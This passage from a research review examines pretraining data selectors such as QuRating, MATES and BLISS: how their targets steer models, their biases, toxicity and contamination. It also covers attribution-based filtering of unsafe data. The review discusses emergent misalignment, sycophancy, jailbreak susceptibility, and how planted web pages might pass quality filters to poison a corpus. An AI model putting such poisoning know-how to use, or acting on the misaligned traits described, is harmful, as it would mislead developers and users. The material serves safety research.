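Kim and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion parameters, selecting data with a rule based on word frequencies instead of a learned scorer. They continued pretraining a partly trained model on either about two trillion tokens of their usual mixture or 200 billion tokens in which the web text had passed the filter. The short run achieved 70% of the long run's improvement on MMLU and slightly exceeded its improvement on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. The later part of a long run often adds little, so a short run on unfiltered data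 might also have achieved much of the improvement. They did not train a model on 200 billion tokens of the unfiltered mixture, so we don't know how much the filter contributed.

QuRating, MATES and BLISS themselves have been tested only on models of up to about three billion parameters. Meta-rater used QuRating's ratings as four of its 25 scores in a 7.2-billion-parameter run, but that experiment can't show how much those four contributed.

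## How far does the choice of target steer what the model learns?

Every selector favours text that serves a stated target, and changing the target changes which benchmarks improve. QuRating's target is a quality named in a prompt, such as educational value. In MATES and BLISS, the target is low loss on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of passages from novels. People can guess that word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone.

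### Three documents, two targets

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and a selector must rank a short story, a chemistry lesson and a biography of a chemist, whose gradients are (3, 0), (1, 3) and (2.5, 2). Let the gradient of the reference loss, g_ref, be (2, 0) if the reference set consists of passages from novels and (0, 2) if it consists of chemistry questions. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on a document with gradient g_x lowers the reference loss by about 0.01 × (g_ref · g_x). A step on the story therefore lowers the loss on the novel passages by about 0.01 × (2 × 3 + 0 × 0) = 0.06.

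| Document | Target: novels | Target: chemistry questions | Target: half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short story | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.030 |
| Chemistry lesson | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| Biography of a chemist | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.045 |

The story ranks first under one target and last under the other. Mixing the targets puts the biography first, although it ranks second under both. A selector that kept only the top document would keep a different one under each target and under the mix.

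### Why LAMBADA?

Both groups followed DsDm in using LAMBADA, and Hao and colleagues also cite its demand for broad context.

MATES also checks how well LAMBADA accuracy tracks average benchmark accuracy. Across checkpoints of its model, the rank correlation between the two was 0.877. LAMBADA accuracy correlated less strongly with accuracy on ARC-E and PIQA, two of the benchmarks in that average.

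This is a reason to prefer LAMBADA to those two, but it is weaker than it looks. Most scores rise as a model trains, so two benchmarks can be highly correlated across checkpoints even if different documents improve them. The selector also requires that a document that lowers LAMBADA loss now will help on other tasks.

LAMBADA also has a practical advantage. The share of documents with a positive influence was more than 20% higher with LAMBADA as the reference than with the alternatives Yu and colleagues tried. They suggest this is because LAMBADA resembles ordinary pretraining. They also found that ARC-E produced more positive influences when they wrote out the answers as text than when the model had to pick a letter, which supports this explanation.

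### Changing the reference set

To test other targets, Yu and colleagues took the 410-million-parameter MATES model at step 50,000 and trained it for 200 more steps on text sampled by measured influence. They repeated this with four reference sets. The table shows the average score over all nine tasks and the individual scores for the four tasks that best show the differences.

| Reference set | ARC-E | OBQA | HellaSwag | BoolQ | Nine-task average |
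|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 42.2 | 30.8 | 41.9 | 59.1 | 45.9 |
| ARC-E, multiple choice | 42.4 | 30.4 | 41.1 | 58.0 | 45.5 |
| ARC-E, written answers | 43.0 | 31.8 | 40.7 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| FLAN | 45.1 | 32.0 | 40.5 | 56.2 | 46.0 |

Using ARC-E's training questions as the reference raised the ARC-E score by 0.2 or 0.8 points and slightly lowered the average. Using FLAN, a collection of instruction-style tasks, raised ARC-E by 2.9 points, even though FLAN is a less direct target. FLAN also lowered BoolQ by 2.9 points and HellaSwag by 1.4, so its average was almost the same as LAMBADA's.

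Each of these three FLAN differences is roughly two standard errors or more, counting only the error from sampling test items. But scores on single tasks can move by several points in the last 200 steps for no clear reason. All four models also shared the same first 50,000 steps, most of them on text selected for LAMBADA. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of target can shift a nearly finished model's scores, but it gives very little evidence about training with a different target from the start.

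Hao and colleagues trained 410-million-parameter models for longer, on 10 billion tokens, the first half of which were randomly selected. They used BLISS with LAMBADA, ARC-E, PIQA or SQuAD (a reading comprehension dataset) as the reference set. Each reference set beat random selection on most tasks, though not on BoolQ. LAMBADA had the highest average, 1.15 points above random selection. A mixture of all four sets averaged 44.08, compared with 44.7 for LAMBADA alone in the same setting.

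Hao and colleagues attribute LAMBADA's lead to its broad coverage of domains, but that description fits poorly because LAMBADA consists of passages from novels. They also suggest that a single source gives a more coherent signal than a mixture. That may be true, but LAMBADA's lead is 0.6 points, and two runs of the same recipe can differ by about that much.

### Stronger evidence from full runs

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* gives the clearest evidence that a target steers a model, because it trained its 1.2-billion-parameter models entirely on selected text, for 30 billion tokens. The table gives results for one version of its selector.

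| Benchmark | Random | Target: this benchmark only | Target: all six benchmarks | FineWeb-Edu classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 51.6 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 55.3 |
| TriviaQA | 15.6 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 20.1 |
| ARC-C | 28.5 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 34.3 |
| MMLU | 30.2 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 32.8 |

Gains of nine points on HellaSwag and almost seven on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, are far too large to be noise. Selecting data for six targets at once reduced the gain on every benchmark. But selecting for ARC-C or MMLU did no better than a general filter for educational value. These experiments also don't show what a model loses by specialising, because each single-target model was tested only on its target benchmark.

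A simpler way of matching text to a target may work as well as measuring influence. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods, using LAMBADA as the reference set. One was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the reference set. The comparison trained one-billion-parameter models from steps 10,000 and 30,000 for another 200 steps on selected web text.

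| Selection | Seven-task average, from step 10,000 | Seven-task average, from step 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.7 | 49.8 |
| BM25 | 47.5 | 50.3 |
| MATES | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 47.7 | 50.6 |

BoolQ alone accounts for more than half of MATES's gain at the earlier checkpoint. Jiao and colleagues also report each method's results at its best sampling temperature, and at other temperatures some methods did worse than random selection. These short runs give no sign that influence steers a model better than word matching does.

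### Could the target be a safety property?

MATES and BLISS need only a loss to minimise, so a designer could replace LAMBADA with, for example, conversations in which an assistant declines dangerous requests. The QuRating, MATES and BLISS papers did not try anything like this. The nearest attempt, *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model. It used bilevel optimisation to select fine-tuning examples that would preserve a model's safety training. Hao and colleagues name SEAL as the work most closely related to BLISS.

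SEAL's lower level trains a language model on weighted fine-tuning examples, and its upper level adjusts the weights to lower the model's loss on a "safe" dataset. Each example has its own weight, so SEAL needs no score model. SEAL also avoids the inverse Hessian by training two copies of the language model, one on both the safe dataset and the weighted examples, and the other on the weighted examples alone. If the first copy has a loss of 2.4 on some example and the second has 1.9, learning the safe dataset made that example harder to fit, so SEAL lowers its weight. The main experiments left out the second copy to save memory and treated its loss as zero.

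The fine-tuning pool contained 90,000 ordinary instructions from the SlimOrca dataset and 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations. SEAL kept the top 80%. GPT-4 then compared the responses of each model fine-tuned on selected data with those of a model fine-tuned on the whole pool. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the selected-data model on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests.

| Selection | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Merlinite-7B |
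|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 56.3% | 50.0% |
| DSIR | 54.0% | 56.4% |
| SEAL | 69.3% | 61.5% |

It is doubtful that SEAL's target was safety. The safe dataset was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca, the source of the ordinary part of the pool. The unsafe conversations came from elsewhere, so a selector could do well by keeping whatever resembled SlimOrca. When Shen and colleagues used a different safe dataset and a pool without deliberately harmful examples, SEAL scored 52.6% on HEx-PHI, compared with 53.5% for random selection.

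SEAL's advantage also depended on how much data it kept. On Merlinite, with smaller models used to train the selector, keeping 80% of the data improved the average safety win rate by 15.7 to 19.1 points over no selection, compared with 5.0 points for a random 80%. At 20%, SEAL gained 14.2 to 14.5 points and random selection gained 15.2. Presumably, less fine-tuning does less damage to the safety training a model already has. A developer who can discard most of the data may not need a selector to protect that training.

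### Tracing unwanted behaviour to training examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. MATES uses such estimates to find helpful text, but researchers can also use them to find and remove the examples behind unwanted behaviour. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed 97 unsafe conversations from the ToxicChat dataset, or 65 from XSTest, into about 41,600 harmless ones. They also added more than 120 examples in which an assistant responds safely to an unsafe prompt.

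Their method, DABUF, ranks training examples by how closely their gradients align with those of known unsafe examples. They removed the top 100, retrained the model and tested it on unsafe prompts it had not seen. The table shows how many prompts produced an unsafe response. Wildguard is a classifier trained to recognise harmful text.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3-8B, ToxicChat | Llama-3-8B, XSTest | Gemma-2-9B, ToxicChat | Gemma-2-9B, XSTest |
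|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 28 of 30 | 10 of 20 | 27 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Minus Wildguard's top 100 | 27 of 30 | 3 of 20 | 24 of 30 | 4 of 20 |
| Minus DABUF's top 100 | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 30 | 3 of 20 |
| Harmless conversations only | 20 of 30 | 0 of 20 | 25 of 30 | 14 of 20 |

DABUF did better than Wildguard in all four columns, but three of the leads are only one or two prompts. On XSTest with Llama, DABUF produced the safer model even though it found slightly fewer of the planted examples (57 to Wildguard's 59, based on the reported precision). Pan and colleagues argue that attribution finds the examples that do the most damage, which would explain this result, but a two-prompt lead is too small to establish it. The filtered Gemma models were safer than those trained only on harmless conversations, probably because the filtered data still contained examples of safe responses.

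Attribution methods also handle those safe responses poorly. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, LESS scored 0.63. Adding refusals of harmful requests to the harmless data lowered its score to 0.37, while Wildguard's barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. Attribution methods mistook many refusals for unsafe text because the two look alike, and removing refusals could make a model less safe.

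*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applies similar methods to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. It describes removing the most or least influential examples from datasets such as bad career advice, and comparing the results with random removal. Wildguard labels every example in these datasets harmful, so its labels can't identify the most influential ones.

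*Concept Influence* (2026) found better tools for such filtering than influence functions. On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, two methods based on directions in the model's internal activations were better at reducing sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Methods of this type also did better on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, for both sycophancy and a trait labelled "evil". But the same data can affect models differently, and fine-tuning on insecure code did not misalign the Llama model at all.

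*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) filters examples using signals in their content that predict misalignment. Training on UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, added the least misalignment with this filter for all four models tested, though a classifier tied with it on one model. After the experimenters made 10% of the data sycophantic, the filter's lead grew, while removing half the data at random did not help.

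### Obstacles to a safety target in pretraining

All these safety experiments use small fine-tuning datasets, in which unsafe examples make up from about 0.2% to 100% of the data. In pretraining, the rarity of relevant examples causes two problems. The first is in the reference set. Suppose two of 1,000 reference passages concern dangerous requests. A document lowers the loss by 0.5 on each of those two and raises it by 0.002 on each of the other 998. The average loss then rises by about 0.001, so MATES would count the document as slightly harmful despite its large effect on the behaviour of interest. A reference set containing only passages about dangerous requests would solve this, but the selector would then ignore general ability unless the designer added a second target.

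The second problem is that relevant sequences may be rare in the pool. If one sequence in 100,000 affects the behaviour, the 80,000 sequences that MATES first measures would contain an average of 0.8 such sequences, with a 45% chance of containing none. Its scorer would have almost nothing to learn from. Pan and colleagues avoided this by scoring every example, which is feasible for 42,000 conversations but not for all of C4.

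Even a clearly unsafe response consists mostly of ordinary words. Pan and colleagues found that when they traced a long response as a whole back to training data, these words obscured the signal from the few unsafe ones. They therefore used a classifier to find likely unsafe training examples, checked fewer than 200 by hand, and used the confirmed ones as the target. This works better, but their method, DABUF, then relies on the kind of classifier it is supposed to improve on. It doesn't need one for shorter outputs. In a test with 150 gender-biased examples among 10,000 biographies, removing the 100 examples DABUF ranked highest narrowed the gender gap in occupation predictions from 0.16 to 0.14 for Llama and from 0.08 to 0.02 for Gemma.

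The influences of individual examples may also not add up to their combined influence. On ToxicChat with Llama, DABUF's top 100 included 51 of the 97 unsafe examples, but removing them eliminated only two of the eight extra unsafe responses. If many examples teach the same behaviour, each can have little influence by itself, and those that remain may be enough to teach it. The numbers are too small to prove that this happened.

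A small reference set is also easy to overfit. Random error in an influence score shrinks with the square root of the number of reference examples, so with 30 examples it would be nearly six times as large as with the 1,024 that MATES uses. Selecting the highest-scoring documents from millions then favours documents that match the quirks of the 30 examples. A designer could detect this by testing the model on a second set with different sources and wording. The test should measure the model's responses as well as its loss, because a model can learn to predict a refusal in a transcript without learning to refuse.

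## What else changes in the corpus and the model when text is selected for quality?

Selecting text for quality changes which subjects, people and languages the corpus covers, and strict selection changes the coverage much more than loose sampling does. The effects on the model beyond benchmark accuracy are less clear. The best evidence on toxicity is about an older kind of quality filter, which made models better at answering questions but also more likely to produce toxic text.

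### Whose web pages does QuRating keep?

Wettig and colleagues audited QuRating on *AboutMe* (Lucy and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of about 10 million web pages in which people and organisations describe themselves. The dataset records each page's topic and region, and the social role its author claims. Wettig and colleagues kept 10% of the pages, sampling at temperature 2, and calculated what percentage of each group remained. A figure above 10 means the group's share of the corpus grew. The table gives the highest and lowest percentages, some of which equal those of other groups after rounding.

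| Criterion | Topics, most and least kept | Roles, most and least kept | Regions, most and least kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Art and galleries 14, equipment 7 | Art therapist 17, MVP 7 | Southern Europe 12, Eastern Asia 8 |
| Facts and trivia | Research and universities 16, women's fashion 7 | Postdoctoral fellow 19, manicurist 6 | Central Asia 13, Southern Asia 10 |
| Educational value | Research and universities 16, women's fashion 6 | Pathologist 18, band 6 | Sub-Saharan Africa 10, Eastern Asia 8 |
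| Required expertise | Research and universities 18, women's fashion 7 | Postdoctoral fellow 22, "mommy" 6 | Eastern Europe 12, Pacific Islands 10 |

Some of these changes follow directly from the questions GPT-3.5 answered. Researchers' pages tend to require more expertise, and unsurprisingly, every criterion kept only 7% of pages about online stores. The effect on roles is harder to defend. Wettig and colleagues point out that selecting for facts or expertise removes more of the pages linked to conventionally female roles, such as manicurist, beauty therapist and quilter. Selecting for educational value removes more pages by musicians. Differences between regions are smaller.

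Unlike top-k selection, sampling at temperature 2 limits all these differences, because a rating one standard deviation higher multiplies a page's odds of being selected by only 1.6.

| Group | Criterion | % kept, sampling at τ = 2 | % kept, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and universities | Required expertise | 18 | 47 |
| Online stores | Required expertise | 7 | 2 |
| Postdoctoral fellows | Required expertise | 22 | 66 |
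| "Momma" | Required expertise | 6 | 1 |
| Classroom teachers | Educational value | 17 | 45 |
| Bands | Educational value | 6 | 1 |
| Southern Europe | Writing style | 12 | 20 |
| Southern Asia | Writing style | 8 | 5 |

When pages were selected for expertise, a postdoctoral fellow's page was about four times as likely to be kept as a page by a "momma" under sampling, but more than 40 times as likely under top-k selection. A group favored by one criterion can also be disfavored by another. Sampling for writing style kept 16% of wedding planners' pages, while top-k selection for expertise kept almost none.

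The figures for teachers are probably high because the educational-value rating is too high for some pages that are about schools but teach nothing, such as a teacher's description of herself. Wettig and colleagues suggest that a better prompt or a stronger judge, such as GPT-4, might correct this.

The MATES and BLISS papers contain no such audit; the closest is the four examples of highly ranked text that Yu and colleagues give for MATES. Hao and colleagues argue that BLISS avoids the biases of pretrained models because it uses no pretrained models. But it still favours text that lowers the loss on LAMBADA, and it keeps the top 20% without random sampling. QuRating's audit suggests that such a cut-off could nearly eliminate some groups, but it doesn't show which groups those would be under BLISS.

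### Languages other than English

QuRating also favours English, even though the prompt told GPT-3.5 to ignore language. Wettig and colleagues noticed this when they compared ratings of Wikipedia articles in different languages. They attribute the bias to GPT-3.5's judgments. The QuRater may add to it, because all the Wikipedia pairs in its training data were in English.

Strict selection may therefore remove much of the text in other languages. Wettig and colleagues kept Wikipedia's share of the training data fixed, but top-k selection still made the models much worse at predicting held-out Wikipedia text. The table gives perplexities for three of the corpus's domains.

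| Selection | Wikipedia | GitHub (code) | ArXiv (scientific papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.46 | 2.58 | 5.21 |
| Educational value, τ = 2 | 9.51 | 2.55 | 5.09 |
| Educational value, top-k | 18.66 | 2.94 | 5.26 |
| Facts and trivia, τ = 2 | 9.61 | 2.55 | 5.12 |
| Facts and trivia, top-k | 32.15 | 2.99 | 5.53 |
| Facts and trivia, lowest-rated only | 11.48 | 3.27 | 6.57 |

Training on the text rated highest for facts more than tripled perplexity on Wikipedia, while training on the text rated lowest raised it by only a fifth. The most likely explanation is that the top-rated articles were mostly in English, so the model had seen little of the other languages in the test text. This is an inference, because Wettig and colleagues did not report these results by language. Using DSIR to select text resembling English Wikipedia also raised perplexity on Wikipedia as a whole, to 18.26. Sampling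 at temperature 2 barely changed perplexity on Wikipedia.

### What the three papers did not test

QuRating, MATES and BLISS did not test models for toxic output, social bias, memorised personal data, truthfulness or hazardous knowledge. All their benchmarks were in English, and none was devoted to code or mathematics. Except for QuRating's instruction-tuning test, they tested models only before post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

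Wettig and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They write that the effects of skewed data on language models are not yet well documented but could include stereotyping or poor performance on tasks outside the usual benchmarks. They recommend adding some languages and topics by hand and checking models for bias before wide use. Hao and colleagues write that their work has many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

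Selecting text to suit some tasks can make a model worse at others. Kim and colleagues selected text to match seven benchmarks, then tested models on those seven and four others, with three training runs per method. One experiment used 3.33-billion-parameter models and text from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages filtered for educational value. Selecting with DSIR left the average on the seven target benchmarks unchanged at 62.8 but lowered the average on the other four from 44.9 to 43.4. Kim and colleagues' own filter, which matches word frequencies, raised both averages, by 1.8 and 0.8 points respectively.

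The perplexities in the table above are the three papers' main evidence on code and science, but perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can write a working program or solve an equation. Sampling at temperature 2 made the models slightly better at predicting both kinds of text, while top-k selection made them worse at predicting code. Word frequencies are also a poor guide to these abilities. Kim and colleagues' measure of word overlap predicted which corpus would do best on English question answering, but not on tests of grammar, arithmetic or other languages.

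### Quality filters can increase toxic output

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to see how filtering, text sources and the age of the data affect a model. Their quality filter, a classifier Google had used for its PaLM and GLaM language models, gives high scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The table shows the percentage change in question-answering scores when they filtered C4 with it, relative to a model trained on all of C4.

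| Text kept | All questions | Questions from books | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 91% | +2.5 | −2.2 | +6.4 |
| Best 84% | +1.0 | −4.0 | −0.3 |
| Best 73% | +1.2 | −3.5 | +1.0 |
| Best 46% | +0.7 | −6.7 | +0.8 |
| Worst 73% | −3.1 | +2.1 | −2.7 |

The quality filter raised the average score even though it left less text to train on, but it also made the models produce more toxic text. Longpre and colleagues measured toxicity with prompts about gender, race and religion that tend to elicit toxic or biased replies, and with excerpts from web pages. They scored the continuations with the Perspective API, a classifier that detects insults, threats and obscenity. These tests cover only part of social bias, because a polite sentence can still express a stereotype.

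The increase is hard to explain from the corpus. Longpre and colleagues found little difference in profanity or toxicity between the text their filter rated high and the text it rated low. Greater capability may not fully explain the increase either. A more capable model might continue a hostile prompt more faithfully, and the filtered models were about 2% better at identifying toxic text. But the model trained on the worst-rated text also produced more toxic output, although it was worse at answering questions. If the model trained on all of C4 had an unusually low toxicity score by chance, every filter would appear to increase toxicity.

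In a second corpus, the Pile, books had some of the highest quality scores but also the most profane, toxic and sexual content. When Longpre and colleagues left books out of the training data, toxic output fell by 6.2% and question-answering scores fell by 2.7%. Leaving out Wikipedia raised toxic output by 4.2%. A filter that favors text resembling both books and Wikipedia could therefore raise or lower toxic output.

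MATES and BLISS use passages from novels as their reference set, so they might favour text with the same mix of good prose and harsh language. The effect may be small, because the original version of C4 excludes every page that contains a word from a list of obscene terms. QuRating's ratings are uncertain because OpenAI's and Microsoft's content filters blocked GPT-3.5 from judging about 4,300 of the 250,000 pairs, so the QuRater learned nothing from those comparisons. QuRating and MATES have published trained models, which other researchers could test for toxicity without new pretraining.

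Quality selection might also make the corpus older. Longpre and colleagues found that more recent C4-style web text was slightly less toxic but had lower quality scores. They also found that each year between the pretraining data and the test data lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points on average, even after fine-tuning on data from the same period as the test data. A selector that favoured older pages could leave a model out of date, and the benchmarks in the three papers would probably not reveal it.

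### Personal data and test questions

Quality filtering changes what kind of personal data a corpus contains. Compared with C4 as a whole, the pages that Longpre and colleagues' filter rated highly had 1.6 to 1.8 times as many names but fewer email addresses, postal addresses and phone numbers. That looks better for privacy, since contact details are often more sensitive than names. Books were again an exception, with the most personal information of any source in the Pile.

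A model is more likely to memorise this information if it trains on it repeatedly. If a selector keeps a fifth of the corpus, a training run of the same length uses each remaining page five times as often on average. Selection would therefore reduce the risk for people whose pages it removes and increase it for people whose pages it keeps. If the AboutMe results are a guide, strict selection for expertise would shift the risk towards researchers. One could test this by comparing how often models trained on selected text and on randomly sampled text reproduce passages from their training data.

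Selection can also increase the amount of benchmark text in the corpus. Kim and colleagues searched samples of up to a million documents from several corpora for any 13-word sequence that also appears in a benchmark item. The table gives the percentage of benchmark items with a match.

| Benchmark | C4 | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3.14 | 11.25 |
| SciQ | 0.25 | 4.91 |
| MMLU | 0.37 | 1.39 |

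An educational filter favours the kind of material people use to write science questions, so the higher figures for FineWeb-Edu make sense. But the two corpora also differ in other ways, so the filter may not account for the whole gap. A match on BoolQ is fairly harmless, because the test supplies the passage anyway and the match doesn't reveal the answer. Matches on SciQ are more worrying, because Kim and colleagues couldn't rule out that matching text had raised SciQ scores, and SciQ is one of the nine tasks used to compare MATES and BLISS.

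Contamination doesn't explain most of the benefit of Kim and colleagues' filter. On another corpus, they removed every document that matched a benchmark item, selected again and retrained the model. The gain on the target tasks fell from 4.1 to 3.4 points. The QuRating, MATES and BLISS experiments would need a similar check.

### Could a planted document pass the filter?

Someone who wants to influence a model can publish web pages, hoping that developers will train on them. A quality filter removes planted pages that look like spam, but it can increase the share of the corpus made up of well-written ones. None of QuRating's four criteria measures whether a text is true or safe.

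The size of the effect depends on the sampling rule. The table shows about how many of 100 planted pages would reach the training set if ratings followed a bell curve and the selector kept 30 billion of 260 billion tokens, as in QuRating's experiments.

| Rating of the planted pages | Random selection | Sampling, τ = 2 | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 12 | 17 | 0 |
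| 2 standard deviations above average | 12 | 26 | 100 |
| 3 standard deviations above average | 12 | 39 | 100 |

Top-k selection would exclude all planted pages with ordinary ratings but keep those with very high ones. Sampling would have a smaller effect in both cases. These effects are only calculated, and none of the three papers reports an experiment with planted documents. To be selected by MATES or BLISS, a planted page would need a high predicted influence, which is harder to guess from how well the page is written than a QuRating rating is. Both methods also rescore the corpus during training, so a page selected in one round may be rejected in the next.

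### Truthfulness and hazardous knowledge

QuRating's ratings for facts and trivia don't measure truth, because GPT-3.5 judged which text had more facts without checking any sources. Wettig and colleagues found that the word "trivia" helped GPT-3.5 choose texts with facts about niche subjects, including fictional worlds. A page full of precise but false claims could therefore get a high rating. Edu-QuRating's separate criterion for factual accuracy might help, but it too depends on what the judge model learned in training.

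The benchmark results are weak evidence of whether the models learned false answers, because the models know so few of the correct ones. At temperature 2, selecting for educational value raised the score on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, from 4.1% to 4.3%. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, the score rose from 25.7% to 27.1%.

Selecting for expertise could increase hazardous knowledge along with useful knowledge. In the AboutMe audit, this criterion favoured research, medicine and software, and strict selection roughly doubled its preference for medicine and software. But those pages are people's descriptions of themselves, so they are unlikely to contain much dangerous technical detail. Longpre and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, gave low scores to biomedical papers, academic papers and code. The relationship between "quality" and hazardous knowledge therefore varies between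 selectors, and developers would have to measure the effect of each one separately.

### Do the effects survive post-training?

Most people use language models only after post-training, which could reduce the effects of selection or make them irrelevant. To test QuRating's models after instruction tuning, Wettig and colleagues fine-tuned the educational-value model and the random-selection model on 10,000 ShareGPT conversations, then compared their responses to 1,000 new instructions. The educational-value model had a 57.3% win rate, which suggests that some of the benefit of selection survives. If the 1,000 verdicts are independent, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so chance in the choice of instructions is unlikely to explain the result.

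The test compared only one pretrained model of each kind, and GPT-4 judged which response was better overall, so a win may reflect style as much as knowledge. It also didn't measure whether the two models refuse harmful requests equally often.

Longpre and colleagues also fine-tuned their models before testing them, so the 2.5% gain in question answering remained after fine-tuning. But training a model to answer questions is a much narrower change than turning it into a general assistant. Kim and colleagues write that a controlled study would be needed to establish whether the influence of a corpus's vocabulary lasts through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

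Pretraining data appears to affect safety after post-training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 25 data recipes, each a particular combination of sources, filtering and deduplication. For each recipe, they took three one-billion-parameter models pretrained with different seeds and made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in different orders. They then measured how often the resulting 150 models failed to refuse harmful requests.

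| Source of the differences between models | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The data recipe was probably the largest influence, though the intervals are wide. The recipes differ in many ways besides quality filtering, so these figures don't show how much of the effect comes from selection.

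### How many models does a safety comparison need?

Random variation between models accounts for the other half of the variance, which makes it risky to compare recipes using one model each. Chang and colleagues found that such a comparison reversed the ranking based on all six models per recipe 23.4% of the time. That is close to what the table predicts. If R is the recipe's share of the variance and all the differences follow bell curves, the chance of ranking two recipes wrongly is

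arccos(√R) / π

With R = 0.49, this gives a 25% chance of error. By the same formula, repeating only the post-training and averaging the two results would lower it to 24%. Using three pretraining runs per recipe, each with its own post-training, would lower it to 17%, and using ten would lower it to 10%. Repeating post-training takes much less compute than repeating pretraining, but it does little to reduce the noise from pretraining, which is the larger source.

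Comparing selectors would probably be harder than comparing these recipes, because QuRating, MATES and BLISS can all draw from the same corpus. Their effects on safety may therefore be more alike, and random variation would then reverse their ranking more often. Random variation could also have affected Longpre and colleagues' finding that quality filters increase toxic output, since they appear to have trained only one model for each filter setting.

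## Can filtering the corpus keep dangerous knowledge or unwanted behaviour out of a model?

Filtering can keep much specialised knowledge, such as the details of dangerous viruses, out of models of up to about seven billion parameters, with little loss of general ability. It works less well on behaviour, where adding text that shows good behaviour has helped more than removing text that shows bad behaviour.

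### Why a hazard filter can't afford many misses

A quality selector can misjudge many documents and still be useful, because training averages over millions of them. If a tenth of the selected documents are poor, training is slightly less efficient. Safety filtering is harder because hazardous text is rare, and the model may still learn the hazardous content from the few documents the filter misses.

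Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents and one in 10,000 is hazardous. A filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
| Removed | 9,500 | 999,900 |
| Left in | 500 | 98,990,100 |

More than 99% of the removed documents are harmless, but the corpus loses only 1% of its harmless text. That loss matters little to a developer who has more text than the training budget can use. It is more serious if the false alarms are concentrated in one subject. If biology makes up 2% of the corpus and half the false alarms are biology documents, the filter removes a quarter of the biology text.

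The 500 hazardous documents left in may be a bigger problem. A stricter threshold might catch 99% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. That would leave 100 hazardous documents but remove five million harmless ones.

### Hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous topics. Their strong filter removes every document that contains at least two of these terms, 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The weak filter differs only in the final stage, a more scientific mix of 50 billion tokens, where it passes the flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared about half of them.

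On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. But more than a third of the test set was hazardous. If one in 10,000 documents in the real corpus were hazardous, only about one in 860 of the removed documents would be. The true rate is unknown because O'Brien and colleagues found it too difficult to label enough of the corpus. Even the weak filter removed a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19 and a programmer's question about protecting source code.

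They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is fairly harmless itself but related to making biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark, against 25% for guessing, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. In a second version, the model doesn't see the options, and the software chooses the one to which the model gives the highest probability.

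| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The strong filter reduced the score to chance when the answer options were hidden. When they were shown, the strong filter removed only 42% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, and the weak filter removed only 50%. Some of the remaining margin may come from skill at spotting likely answers rather than knowledge of biology.

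The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, where the score rose from 47.1 to 54.1. O'Brien and colleagues appear to have trained one model per filter setting, so the rise is probably variation between runs. The results make a large loss of general ability unlikely, but don't rule out a loss of a point or so.

An experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. They found no significant drop in performance on code, prose, or harmless chemistry and biology questions, but the mathematics results were noisy. The unfiltered model scored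 less than nine points above chance, so there was little measurable knowledge to remove.

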